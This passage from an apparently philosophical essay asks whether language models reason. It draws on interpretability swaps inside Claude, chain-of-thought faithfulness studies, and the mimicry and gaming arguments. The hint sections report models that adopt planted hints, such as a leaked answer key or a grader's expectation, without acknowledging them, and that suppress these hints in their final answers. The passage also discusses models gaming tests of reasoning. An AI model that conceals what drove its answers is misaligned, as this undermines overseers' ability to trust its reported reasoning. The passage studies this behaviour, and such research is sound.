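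The features for adding last digits are also active outside explicit sums. The one for 6 plus 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A commercial model therefore uses the same procedure for plain sums and journal dates, which is evidence of computation that isn't tied to specific content, even though part of the procedure is a memorised table.

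A toy model can have a more uniform method of addition than Claude's. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the kind of addition we do with clocks, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It first memorised examples, but eventually learned to place the numbers around a circle and add by moving along it. Anyone who says that real reasoning needs one uniform method would have to rank this network above Claude at addition, even though this kind of addition is all the network can do.

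Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Their work shows that a commercial model sometimes uses intermediate steps, but not how often it does so.

### Concepts that a model can report and reuse

Later work at Anthropic gives some idea of how often the steps can be changed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each token, it finds an activation pattern that, on average over a thousand prompts, tends to make the model produce that token now or later. Researchers can then see which words a model is disposed to produce at a given moment, even if it never writes them.

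Researchers gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle step with a random alternative. The answer changed to match the new step in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

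The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the patterns for the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model had used "spider" before it reached "8".

They also compared these patterns with what ordinary probes find. For each middle step, they built a probe without using the lens and split what it found into a part that lens patterns could account for and a remainder. The first part was only 10 to 15 per cent of the total variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens patterns. Most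 of what the probe found therefore met the information condition but did little to guide the answer.

The functionalist also requires a state to play the same role in different inferences. Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing France with China inside the model during questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Over a wider range of questions that included months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures came when the original concept had barely appeared in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens misses them.

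Some tasks don't depend on these patterns at all. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
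| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence, and the model still detected it after the swap. So the model must also store information about the language somewhere else, which it uses to continue the text. The pattern for "Spanish" matters when the model has to name the language or derive something from it.

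When the researchers removed the most active patterns across a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. But it did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding an answer in a passage, and answering a standard set of multiple-choice questions. A good score on those multiple-choice questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the conclusion of one step in the next. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

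Gurnee and colleagues compare all this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so it helps that others have examined the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that while they were commenting on the study, Anthropic was still developing it, partly in response to their queries. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, applies the lens to an open model in a small example.

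These experiments support functionalist accounts of inference more than Boghossian's. They identify a state for "spider" that leads to the answer "8", but no state that represents the premises as supporting that answer.

### Is structure enough for aboutness?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the states inside the models are about anything. On this view, the results show that some numbers in a network affect others in an orderly way, but the labels "Texas" and "spider" come from the researchers. Other interpretations are possible, as with the symbols in Searle's room. We could interpret Othello-GPT's states as describing 64 lamps that change colour by the same rules as the discs. Every intervention would give the same result, because the result depends only on how the states affect one another and the output.

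Millière and Buckner agree that a matching structure isn't enough by itself, and that the system's success must also depend on the match. A street plan of Turin might happen to match the cracks in a ceiling, but a visitor who uses it to reach the station depends on its matching the streets. On theories of this kind, a state is about something when the system uses the state's structure to keep track of that thing, and the state has a function, perhaps acquired in training, that determines when it is wrong. If such a theory is right, meeting these conditions is all that aboutness requires. The experiments provide evidence that the system uses the structure, and whether the other conditions are met depends on the state's history and its connection with the world.

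This reply is more convincing for some states than for others. Othello-GPT succeeds if it produces legal moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar, allowing only some strings of moves. The model's states might therefore be about a board or only about which strings are allowed.

Claude's internal state for Texas is more plausibly about something in the world, because people who knew about Texas wrote much of what the model learned from. But replacing it with the internal state for California should produce "Sacramento" whether these states are about the two places or only about how people use the words "Texas" and "California". More interventions of the same kind won't settle this. We need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Millière and Buckner say it is still controversial whether language models exploit structures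 that match the real world.

The sceptic still faces the same question about patterns of brain activity as Hattiangadi and Schoubye did, since tracing every step in a brain would also reveal only cells affecting other cells. If she thinks a person's thoughts are about Texas because of conscious experience, then finding a circuit in a brain wouldn't be enough to show that its activity is about anything either.

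## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

Tracing a language model's internal states is slow, specialised work, but many models write out pages of working that anyone can read. It is tempting to treat this chain of thought as the model's reasoning. People who do so may mean any of three things:

- **The text does computational work:** without it, the model would get fewer answers right.
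- **The text is an accurate description:** it tells readers how the model reached its answer.
- **The text is the reasoning:** the written steps are the steps that take the model from the question to the answer.

One of these can be true without the others. A knot in a handkerchief may remind someone of an appointment without describing anything, and a historian can describe a battle accurately without having affected it.

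### What writing things down makes possible

Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of moves, such as "put the first cup in third place". To find the final order, most people would update the positions of the cups after every move. They have to work in series, because the effect of each move depends on where the earlier ones left the cups.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but it needs the results of the layer below. A single pass therefore allows only a fixed number of successive steps, however long the list of moves is. The network can save steps by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, which turns 32 moves into 16 and then into 8, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than there are layers. Writing avoids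 this limit because the network makes another pass for each token and can start from the latest result it has written.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They show that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens. What it can compute depends on how fast t grows with the length of the input, n:

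| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the cups |
| About log n | Possibly a little more, though Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Any task of updating one of a fixed number of states item by item, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

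The result about the cups depends on a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. The positive results concern slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a problem equivalent to following five cups through moves that can produce 60 different orders. Small transformers that wrote down the result of every move were always right, even with 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this writing with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Models trained to answer without writing anything could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A much larger open model, Qwen3-32B, solved 62 per cent of four-move problems with its full chain of thought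 and at most 3 per cent with filler in its place.

The text also seems to matter in ordinary mathematics, although nobody knows how much of that work has to be serial. Erasing the chain of thought lowered four open models' scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences lowered them by less than 5 points. The order of the steps may still matter, because each model had already written them in order and afterwards only had to find the sentence that stated the answer.

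So the written text contributes to the model's computation, at least on serial tasks. But the proofs don't require the text to be true or even readable, so a model could follow the cups just as well in a code that nobody else understood.

### Hints that models don't mention

To check whether a chain of thought is an accurate description, researchers need to know something about what really led to the answer. The usual method is to plant a cause:

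1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They used hints such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then tested models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. These low rates may still be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention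 such cues significantly more often than other models.

Young gave similar hints to 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. An AI judge decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 per cent did, but the rate depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
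| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates differed just as much between models, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The method of judging matters, since the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent when Young used a keyword search backed up by a panel of three other AI judges. We should therefore put little weight on any single figure, though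 in every version of the test some chains leave out a hint that changed the answer.

Models mention hints much less often in their final answers to users than in their chains of thought. In a rougher count based only on keywords, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this kind of gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

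*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a chain of thought may be incomplete rather than false when it omits a hint, because no short text could list everything that influenced a network's answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, sampling many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the others. When the hint was a mark beside the answer or a line of data, sampling more chains hardly raised that chance.

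They are right to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was false, whereas a chain that gives good reasons for an answer but omits the professor's hint may contain no false sentence. But repeated sampling doesn't make the chains that omit the hint less misleading. If a witness gives 16 statements and mentions a bribe in only one of them, the other 15 are still misleading.

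Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down only the considerations that favour her answer, and those might then lead it to choose that answer. The text would help produce the answer, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of why the model favoured it.

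### Traces from the wrong problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested whether the written steps need to relate to the problem at all. In Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues' *Beyond Semantics* (2025), small models learned to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned from examples that included a trace, a written record of how a standard search procedure had explored the maze. For others, the researchers swapped the traces, so each maze came with its correct path but a record of searching a different maze. A third group learned from the paths alone.

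On new mazes of the same kind, the models trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9 per cent of the time. Those trained on swapped traces did so 83.3 per cent of the time, although none of the traces they wrote was valid for the maze they were given. Models trained without traces succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on correct paths then raised the success rate of the model trained on swapped traces to 99.5 per cent, but all its traces were still invalid.

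In the models trained on swapped traces, the text can't be the reasoning. It records a search of a different maze, so the path must come from calculations that the text doesn't describe. It is less clear why irrelevant traces help so much. A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from what the traces mean.

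Experiments with filler tokens offer another possible explanation. Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the models could solve some problems they couldn't solve by answering immediately, such as whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A network can check many groups of three at once, and the dots give it more places to do so. But the dots contain no results, so they can't help with a task like the cups, where each step needs the result of the last. As He and colleagues put it, filler adds width but not depth. Irrelevant traces could be giving the maze models more places to compute in the same way, though the maze experiments don't establish this.

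### Problems too hard to solve without the text

Someone who thinks the text matters can reply that a model can write anything if it doesn't need written steps to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that compute it, and argue that a chain is more informative when the model can't do the task without it.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving Kambhampati, supports this. The researchers trained small models on artificial word problems about things like the number of organs in the manatees of a salt marsh. A program generated the problems, so another program could check every written step. The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. Always answering zero would be right about 15 per cent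 of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From a different problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on traces from different problems did no better on hard questions than a model that wrote no trace. But it could answer nearly all questions with up to four operations, so testing only easy questions would have suggested that the content of the traces doesn't matter. Scrambling the first 10 per cent of sentences did no harm, which is not very surprising because most of the working was still readable.

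Even so, a model can depend on its traces without writing valid ones. At 23 operations, the model trained on correct traces wrote an invalid trace for 31.6 per cent of its correct answers. About half of these traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic but didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Some of those answers may have been correct by luck, since a wrong quantity can happen to have the right value. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

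Whether the written chain of thought is part of the reasoning seems to vary from task to task. We can test this by changing a written step and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. Suppose a model writes that the red cup is now in third place. That sentence plays the role a functionalist assigns to a premise if the model works out the next move from it, but not if changing it makes no difference.

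But the text is never all of the reasoning, because the model gets from one written step to the next inside the network. Someone doing long multiplication may need the figures on paper, but the person still does the multiplying. For the same reason, a written "therefore" isn't enough to satisfy Boghossian's taking condition. Kempt and Lavie call the text a scaffold for further reasoning, which seems more accurate than calling it the reasoning itself.

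### People who give the wrong reasons

People also give inaccurate accounts of why they think what they do. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all of them said no.

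Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about 26 per cent including suspicions they reported later. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

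Nobody concludes from these studies that people can't reason. A model's wrong account of how it reached an answer is therefore not enough to show that it doesn't reason, since the same standard would imply that the man who praised the earrings couldn't reason either.

The comparison is limited, though, because choosing stockings or a face may involve very little reasoning, so these studies mainly show that people are bad at identifying the causes of their preferences. The studies also asked people to explain their choices afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are much more reliable when they say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. A chain of thought seems closer to thinking aloud, because the model writes it before answering. We might therefore expect it to be more accurate than the shoppers' explanations, which makes any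 inaccuracy more troubling.

A closer human parallel to the hint experiments is a student who hears from a professor that the answer is C and then writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor. Her account is misleading, and she may have reasoned badly, but she had to reason to find support for C. A model that does the same may also be reasoning, unless it is only reproducing the kind of argument that usually accompanies such an answer.

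We have plenty of evidence that people reason apart from their own explanations, so finding those explanations unreliable doesn't make us doubt that people reason. But whether language models reason is the point in dispute. Someone who excuses a model's false explanations on the grounds that people give them too can't then treat its clear and sensible explanations as proof that it reasons. She needs evidence that the written steps, or the internal states behind them, lead to the answer.

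## What would count as evidence for each requirement

People who were reasoning wrote much of a language model's training text. A model that imitates that text well enough will produce what looks like reasoning, such as writing "Wait, that can't be right" and going back over a sum, whether or not it reasons.

Odds show how much this matters. When we see a sign of reasoning, we should multiply the odds that a system reasons by

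P(sign | the system reasons) / P(sign | it doesn't reason)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system that reasons has a 0.9 probability of rechecking its sum, and a system that doesn't reason has a 0.1 probability. Seeing a system recheck its sum then multiplies the odds that it reasons by 9, so someone who started with even odds should now be 90 per cent sure that it reasons. If the system learned from human writing, imitation might raise the probability of rechecking without reasoning to 0.8. Seeing it recheck would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1, raising that person's confidence from 50 per cent to 53.

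Ten signs of this kind would multiply the odds that a model reasons by about 3.2 if they were independent, but they provide less evidence than that because imitation could produce them all. The absence of a sign is more informative than its presence. A reasoner fails to show it with probability 0.1 and an imitator with probability 0.2, so its absence halves the odds.

A rare success can be very informative. Suppose a reasoner has a 0.3 probability of solving a new problem, and a non-reasoner has a 0.01 probability. If a system solves the problem, the odds that it is a reasoner increase 30-fold. A good test is therefore one that non-reasoners would hardly ever pass, even if many reasoners would also fail it.

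### Mimicry and gaming

Two philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, make a similar point about consciousness. If we met aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours, they say, we should assume that the aliens were conscious. Otherwise we would have to believe that humans had been inexplicably lucky. But we shouldn't make the same assumption about a robot that behaves just like the aliens, if its designers built it to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. The argument runs roughly like this:

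1. A consciousness mimic has certain outward features because they resemble features that go with consciousness in people.
2. The best explanation of those features is that someone designed them to be convincing, and this explanation works whether or not the mimic is conscious.
3. So the features alone don't justify the conclusion that it is conscious.

Similarly, a hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because they deter birds, so a bird can't tell from the stripes whether the insect stings. A mimic can still have the trait its appearance suggests, as with bees and wasps, which resemble each other and both sting.

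*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if nobody could tell an AI system from a person in any interaction, anyone who treated the two differently would have to rely on metaphysics instead of evidence. But how a developer trained the model is also evidence, just as knowing who printed a banknote can give us excellent evidence that it is forged, even if it looks and feels perfect. The paper makes a better challenge when it asks why people who suspend judgement about the perfect mimic don't also suspend judgement about their neighbours. They can answer that their neighbours have brains like their own, but this won't persuade a functionalist, who doesn't think that reasoning depends on having a brain.

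The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a further difficulty, the gaming problem, in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. If a mouse behaves as though it can feel pain, we needn't worry that it knows what persuades humans and has decided to persuade us, but a language model's training text may well contain everything it needs to be persuasive. Birch would therefore look for signs in the computation behind the behaviour.

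Both arguments apply only in part to reasoning, because we can often check whether reasoning has succeeded. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes but can't sting. Similarly, a model can produce something that looks like a proof but isn't valid, and we can check its validity without knowing what produced it. Schwitzgebel and Pober rightly accept that training models to get right answers makes them less pure mimics, since this training selects for something other than resemblance to people. A right answer still doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers also need to test models on altered problems to rule out memorisation.

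A model that games a test of reasoning by working out what would convince its examiners has reasoned about the examiners. The gaming problem therefore applies to reasoning only in a weaker form, in which the model has picked up convincing phrases without working anything out. This is a serious problem for phrases such as "so", "I was wrong" and "I want to get this right", because no program can check whether the model means them.

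Imitation leads us to see reasoning where there may be none, but looking for human signs of reasoning can also make us miss it. In *AI Consciousness* (2025), Birch argues that any consciousness in AI systems would be profoundly unlike ours. Their reasoning could be too. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 by a two-path method that a teacher wouldn't look for.

### The dispute over a Nature commentary

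In February 2026, the philosophers and scientists Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the evidence for general intelligence in language models is already sufficient. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

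Four authors, three of them at UC San Diego, sort the evidence into three tiers, according to an article by Erika Johnson of the same university. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. They think the leading models have reached the first two. The possibility of imitation weakens some tiers as evidence more than others. We would expect adequate conversation from a system trained on conversations, but a system can't win an olympiad medal just by imitating the style of the solutions.

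In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), the writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio rejects the whole approach. Salvaggio says that engineers design language models to deceive functionalists, and that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. On this view, we should say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, because saying that it does know the law requires a further inference.

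He argues against functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as though it were. That view is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism as philosophers usually understand it. A functionalist can agree with him that behaviour isn't enough.

Calling this "circular" is also too strong. Flying schools train pilots on the same manoeuvres that examiners will ask for, and a pilot who lands safely in a crosswind during the exam can land in a crosswind. Training for a test is a problem only if it lets candidates pass without the ability. Salvaggio more or less concedes this when he discusses programming. He says that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His charge is convincing about a chatbot that seems to console a lonely person, but much less so about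 a model that solves olympiad problems.

Another reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that the claim mistakes high scores on often gameable benchmarks for flexibility in the real world. This objection is easier to test than Salvaggio's, but only if the critics say which real-world tasks would count. The *Nature* commentary calls it dogma when sceptics always predict failure just beyond what models can currently do. Critics can avoid this charge by naming in advance a result that would change their minds, and people who think that models reason ought to do the same.

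Part of the disagreement is over what kind of concept intelligence is. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend on it less. He counts belief and desire as shallow. If reasoning were completely shallow, Block's machine would reason. Reasoning therefore seems to be at least fairly deep, so we have to look inside a model for some of the evidence.

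### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A model needs something like beliefs if it is to accept premises and aim at true conclusions. To find out what people believe, economists can offer them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest using the access we do have and asking whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false. They propose four conditions for calling such a mark a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

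- **Accuracy:** the model mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect it to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the marks in the same way whether the sentences are about cities, numbers or people.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks when it produces its output.

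In an imaginary experiment that illustrates the use requirement, a model reads that it is raining and has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It picks the umbrella. Researchers then change its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the mark to choose.

Accuracy alone isn't enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to classify sentences as true or false very accurately from a model's activations. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this.

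The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth. For example, a probe that detected whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together would correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France", but also accept "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence isn't enough either. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for an internal state that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation, a method that doesn't require researchers to know which of the two is true. But other properties follow nearly the same pattern. If most Westerners believe a sentence, they mostly disbelieve its negation, so in a model trained on what people write, the method could well find a record of popular opinion instead. Researchers can distinguish truth from popular opinion only with sentences that most people are wrong about, such as the claim that the colour red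 enrages bulls.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) then looked for patterns of activation that mark truth even in negated and more complex sentences. They tested for use by altering these patterns and checking whether the model changed its verdict. They also found that a model could mark truth differently in affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) help explain this difference. They found one pattern that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two patterns, so the early failures were at least partly due to the probes. A probe's failure is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has no beliefs.

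Finding a state that met all four conditions would be good evidence that a model keeps track of the truth. It wouldn't show that the model aims to tell the truth because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs are just as useful for deceiving people. But it would help answer the charge of bullshit. If a model's statements depended on what it had marked as true, except when a user asked for fiction, it would be hard to call the model indifferent to the truth.

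### Logging a model's thoughts

Belief is one kind of propositional attitude, a state such as believing, suspecting or wanting something to be the case. The philosopher David Chalmers would like to track all such attitudes in AI systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a "thought logging" system that would use facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, to list its attitudes over time.

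The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* gives a sample log for a game of chess. The system has the goal of winning and is 80 per cent confident that moving its queen to a certain square will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move and makes it. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes. A partial log might cover those that are active or especially important.

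The sample log lists the steps but doesn't record whether the earlier ones led to the later ones. Chalmers suggests adding "reason logging", which would record the system's reasons for each attitude, and "mechanism logging", which would record what produced it internally. A reason log would help with the question about inference because it could show whether a model's belief that it had rained was its reason for concluding that the streets were wet, as Wright requires. To meet Boghossian's requirement, the log would also need an entry recording that the model took the rain to support that conclusion.

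Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers can find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but only one fact at a time. They have also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, but we can't tell from its activity alone whether the model believes something about the bridge, wants something to do with it, or is only reading its name. Methods that find whole propositions mostly find states like beliefs, so we can learn little from them about what a model wants.

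Even the figure of 80 per cent would be hard to obtain. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025) that all three main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. The model's own report of its confidence depends partly on random sampling, and how often it repeats an answer depends on settings the user controls. The third method uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but these apply to words rather than to what the words say. For example, a model might divide its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital" without doubting that they name the right city. This is less of a problem in multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter.

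Like the experiments on Claude's state for Texas, a thought log can't show what a model's states are about without a theory of content. Chalmers adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with facts about algorithms. He hopes logging will help test theories of content, since we have full access to an AI system's internal states. Logging could expose a theory that attributed absurd beliefs to a model, but it couldn't help us choose between two theories that fit the same activations and outputs equally well.

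### Observations for and against

We can sometimes reduce the problem of mimicry by controlling a model's training data. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues that trained models only on sentences with the subject next to the verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them, a pattern they can't have copied from the training text. An experimenter could do the same for inference by training a small model on arguments of up to three steps and testing it on six-step arguments.

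Failures in such experiments also need checking. Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller (2022) found that standard transformers almost completely failed to produce sentence structures more complex than those in their training data. Researchers later attributed some of this failure to accidental features of the test, and the models did significantly better without them.

The table applies these lessons to inference, to the three requirements in the argument from intentionality, and to original intentionality. The last column gives a version of each for which there could be no evidence either way, because any observation would be equally likely whether or not a model met it.

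| Requirement | Should raise confidence | Should lower confidence | A version no observation could touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-governed inference | The model handles longer arguments than any it learned from, and changing an internal premise changes its conclusions to match in several subjects | Its conclusions follow familiar wording even after researchers remove likely sources of interference | The model must grasp that the premises support the conclusion, and no state that represents this support and produces the conclusion would be enough |
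| Grounding | An internal state follows the thing itself where most texts about it are wrong, and training selected the state for doing so | The state follows what people usually write even when the model has better evidence | Only a living body can ground a word, which excludes every language model by definition |
| Aim at truth | The model reports mistakes in kinds of checks it was never trained to question, and what it asserts depends on what it internally marks as true | It asserts what it marks as false whenever a rater would approve | The model must value truth for its own sake, in a way that makes no difference to what it does or how it works |
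| Care | Goals that it learned in separate tasks settle into stable priorities, and it gives up easy successes to protect them | Its priorities change when someone rewords the request | Something must feel at stake for the model, though the feeling has no effect on anything |
| Original intentionality | Training gave a state a function, and the state can be wrong by that standard whatever users take it to mean | Several interpretations fit the state's history and use equally well | A state must be about something in itself, and no facts about its causes, history or use are enough |

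The entries for original intentionality count as evidence only if something like the function theory is true. For Dennett, finding a state with such a function would settle whether a model has original intentionality as far as any evidence could. Searle would say that the finding describes a formal program and so isn't evidence either way.

What a model says about its own concerns is almost worthless as evidence that it cares, because it could be mimicking what people say. Choices in which the model gives something up are better evidence. But stories are full of people who make sacrifices, and a model might imitate those too, so researchers would also have to find the internal state that led to the choice. Butlin's (2025) account of desire, as Millière and Buckner report it, suggests what to look for. It holds that having desires requires using one's goals in practical reasoning and acquiring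 a coherent set of them through learning. Most current agents fall short because designers specify their goals. If care requires feeling, we would also need to know whether the model is conscious, and Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book manuscript, argues that experts don't know this and won't find out.

A version of a requirement may be true even if no observation could test it, and philosophers can still argue about it with imagined cases, as Searle does with the Chinese room. But a sceptic who relies on such a version can't also use a model's mistakes as evidence. If reasoning requires something that makes no difference to performance, a model could lack it without ever making a mistake, or have it and still subtract the small kiwis. A sceptic who thinks the kiwi mistake matters is relying on a requirement that a model could show it meets by performing better.
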